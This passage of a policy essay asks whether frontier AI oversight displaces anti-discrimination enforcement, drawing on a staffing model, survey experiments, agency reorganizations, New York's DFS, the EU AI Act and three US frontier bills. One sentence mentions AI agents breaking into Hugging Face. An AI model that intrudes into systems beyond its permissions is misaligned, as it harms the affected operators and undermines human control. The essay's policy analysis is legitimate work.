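Suppose an agency has 40 staff and a discrimination case takes 2 staff-years, so it closes 20 cases a year. It then takes on three investigations of frontier developers that need 10 staff-years each. Those occupy 30 people for a year, and the remaining 10 can close only 5 discrimination cases.

Now suppose the agency learns from its frontier work how to get usable logs from developers and which experts to hire, and this halves the staff time a discrimination case takes. The agency then closes 10 cases, which is still only half the original number. To get back to 20, it would have to cut the time per case to half a staff-year, a quarter of the original.

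With f frontier investigations and a cost of c staff-years per discrimination case, the agency closes (40 − 10f)/c cases a year:

| Frontier investigations | Staff left for discrimination | Cases closed at 2 staff-years each | Cases closed at 1 staff-year each | Cost per case that restores 20 closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 1.5 staff-years |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 1 staff-year |
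| 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 staff-years |

A small frontier program is thus much more likely to make up for the resources it uses. With one investigation, a 25 percent saving is enough, and a 50 percent saving would give the agency 30 closures instead of 20.

Halving the average staff time per case is optimistic, though, because experience with AI developers helps only in cases that involve AI. If those make up a fifth of the caseload, halving the time they take lowers the average from 2 staff-years to 1.8. With three frontier investigations under way, the agency would close between five and six cases instead of five. It would also lose 30 people immediately but save time only after staff had finished an investigation or two.

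New funding changes the result more than learning does. If each discrimination case took half the staff, the agency would need 20 people for 20 discrimination cases and 30 for the frontier investigations, so it would have to hire 10. At the FTC's average of about $239,000 per employee, that would cost $2.4 million a year. Without the staff savings, it would have to hire 30, at about $7.2 million a year. Either sum is small for a national regulator.

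The model treats staff as interchangeable, but they are not. A manager gains little by moving a fair-lending economist to testing AI systems for hacking skill, so specialization gives discrimination work some protection. In related work on job design, Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers should put easily measured tasks in some jobs and hard-to-measure tasks in others. An agency with both missions would therefore do better with separate teams, each with its own budget, than with one pool of investigators who choose among cases. The two teams could still share document specialists and expert witnesses.

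### What headlines do to public concern

Much of the public dispute about displacement concerns attention rather than staff. Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms such as biased hiring. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others headlines about AI's benefits.

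The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them more. Hoes told the University of Zurich, where both researchers worked, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the result to argue that people should generally assume that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false, though it concedes that this sometimes happens.

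That seems right for individual opinions, at least after one set of headlines. It is weak evidence about agencies, because a participant can be very worried about both dangers, but an appropriations committee can't give the same $10 million to two offices. Suppose participants had to divide $100 between the two kinds of enforcement, and the catastrophic headlines raised the frontier share from $40 to $50. Discrimination enforcement would lose $10 even if everyone reported being as worried about bias as before. An experiment with that design, preferably on legislators' staff, would be more informative.

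Budgets also depend on more than public concern. The civil rights agencies have lost staff since 2025 because the administration disagreed with parts of their mission, not because public concern about bias changed.

Later research suggests that advocates of frontier rules may depend on nearer harms to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. In their own message tests, they found that concern rises more when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Their study did not measure money or staff either. Both studies came out before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and catastrophic headlines may have a different effect now that some describe real events.

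### Institutions with both missions

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with both missions, as its early program covered AI's effects on society, including bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. The institute was not short of money at the time, so the change was a political decision, not the result of overloaded staff neglecting one of their tasks. Britain's equality and data protection regulators still enforce the law on biased systems, but they don't have the institute's engineers.

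The American counterpart changed in a similar way. In March 2025, Wired reported that the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the department turned the institute into CAISI and told it to lead tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. A year later Congress had still not written the center into law, though a House draft would have done so, as FedScoop reported. Another bill, from the House Science Committee, would set up a center to measure AI risks, such as those to national and economic security. The center's name no longer includes "safety", but most of the safety testing continued as security work.

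New York State's Department of Financial Services (DFS) is about to become the best test of whether one regulator can handle both algorithmic discrimination and frontier AI risks. It supervises banks and insurers and has experience with algorithmic bias. When customers accused Apple's credit card of giving women lower limits, the department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. In July 2024 it told insurers to test for unfair discrimination if they use AI or outside consumer data, following steps much like those of the disparate-impact test.

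The state's RAISE Act puts the office for frontier developers in the same department. DFS also has useful security experience. Since 2017 it has required the companies it supervises to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline frontier developers will face. DFS raises most of its money from the industries it supervises. If developers pay for the new office, its costs need not come out of the insurance examiners' budget, which would remove the main cause of crowding-out in the forty-person agency. The act is not yet in force, so there are no results. Useful early evidence would be whether the number of insurance examinations falls and whether examiners and the new office share staff or methods.

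The European Union covers both missions in the AI Act but gives them to different offices. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise most hiring, credit and other high-risk systems. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the office must supply relevant information within 30 days. This allows oversight of general-purpose models to help discrimination enforcement. For example, an authority that suspected a résumé screener of bias could use the AI Office's power over the model's developer without hiring its own frontier specialists. National authorities can't use this process much until the rules for high-risk systems start.

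Discrimination has nevertheless come second in Europe. The AI Office can already enforce its rules, while the EU has postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. Late technical standards and industry pressure probably explain most of that delay, so it's poor evidence that frontier work displaced work on discrimination. The code of practice for general-purpose models is better evidence. Its first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, listed it among further risks to consider, and the risks every signatory had to address were weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation.

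### Three bills and one department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
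| Who evaluates the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Verification, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding federal safety standards |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

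The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Most of it would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. The most practical reason is that the government's testing center is already there. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released an earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have made the center the lead administrator. It would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). It would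 also have let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. To do the same job, the FTC would have to build a technical staff almost from nothing.

The Commerce Department also has political advantages. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan already puts Commerce at the center of its work on standards, export controls and reliability. A Republican president has less reason to veto a bill that builds on that role. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress also has less reason to prefer a commission like the FTC, because the president could dismiss its members anyway.

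The strongest objection is that Commerce exists to promote American business. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Supporters can reply that Commerce already restricts sales on security grounds through export controls. But those controls have been open to bargaining. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a restricted chip in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. A commerce secretary could bargain over a frontier model in the same way.

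The department's capacity is also in doubt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as the center's ability to keep up with every release. The think tank also questions the use of private assessors, suggesting that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could test the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently. That argument favors the SAFE AI Act over the other two. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Commerce sponsor a separate national laboratory, because it thinks no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires.

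Supporters of private verifiers say the government will always be too slow. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes the idea, said that AI is "hard to measure" and changes faster than any law, according to Capitol Releases. He wants independent verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world outcomes. But verifiers, like government offices, are hard to judge by outcomes when success means that a disaster didn't happen. If developers choose among competing verifiers, they have a reason to pick a lenient one, just as employers could pick a lenient auditor under New York City's hiring law.

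Under the July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's bill, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). This wording resembles the FTC's unfairness test, but it weighs the benefits and risks of the whole model rather than those of omitting a particular safeguard, so a valuable model could pass even if its developer had left out a cheap and effective precaution.

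That version also gave older institutions a role. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general would have enforced the reporting and verification duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The technical office would have judged the evidence and experienced litigators would have gone to court, so neither would have needed to learn the other's job. However, a federal body could have restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order from the commerce secretary. The FTC could still have charged a developer with deception, but probably couldn't have used its unfairness authority to stop a model on that ground.

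The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy are also candidates, along with Commerce. A July bill cosponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. That program would also have to propose options for overseeing superintelligence, including nationalization. Either department would bring more security experience than Commerce, but neither has much to do with consumer protection or civil rights.

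### Allies and targets

Supporters of frontier rules also have to decide whether to campaign and write laws together with people who work on discrimination. A joint campaign could attract more allies. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders. Its signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which concentrate on catastrophic risk, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers called for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. They also mentioned safeguards for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots, but not discrimination. Consumer groups were thus willing to support frontier rules without getting anti-bias provisions in return.

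The two groups' interests overlap most on state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years while preserving civil rights law and state rules on how companies use AI. People who cared only about discrimination might have accepted that trade. Yet *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. By December none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy, the Republican sponsor, as wanting to leave room for Utah and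 other states to set their own safeguards.

This is decent evidence that a broad coalition can protect something its members all value, but it doesn't show that a joint law would pass. Congress can leave state laws alone without voting, while a federal anti-bias title would force members to vote on disparate impact, which the administration has been trying to remove from federal enforcement for two years.

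President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the best evidence that combining the two missions can hurt frontier rules. It required developers to report on their most powerful models and told agencies to fight algorithmic discrimination. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement along with the civil rights provisions.

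Some opponents disliked the reporting requirement, so the order might have been revoked even if it had not mentioned discrimination. But later events make linking the two missions look more harmful to frontier oversight. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Part of the frontier program therefore returned under a president who has kept acting against disparate impact. Similarly, California's SB 53, which covers only catastrophic risks, is in force, while Colorado repealed its algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect. Two states are a small sample, and California's legislature is friendlier to regulation than most.

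Separate laws have a political drawback of their own. If frontier safety gets a well-funded regulator and discrimination does not, members of Congress who want to look tough on AI can vote for the frontier safety law and ignore discrimination. Civil rights groups would then lose leverage, because legislators would no longer need their support to pass an AI law, though nobody can observe how much the groups would have gained by withholding that support.

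That bargain may soon matter more. Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a Democratic majority will be more willing to consider anti-bias provisions. But the president can still veto a bill, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, Maloy. Adding a disparate-impact title could lose Maloy's vote while appealing to Democrats who already support the bill. Requiring the frontier regulator to answer technical questions from civil rights agencies, as the EU's law does, would face much less political opposition and would give those agencies the help they are least able to buy.
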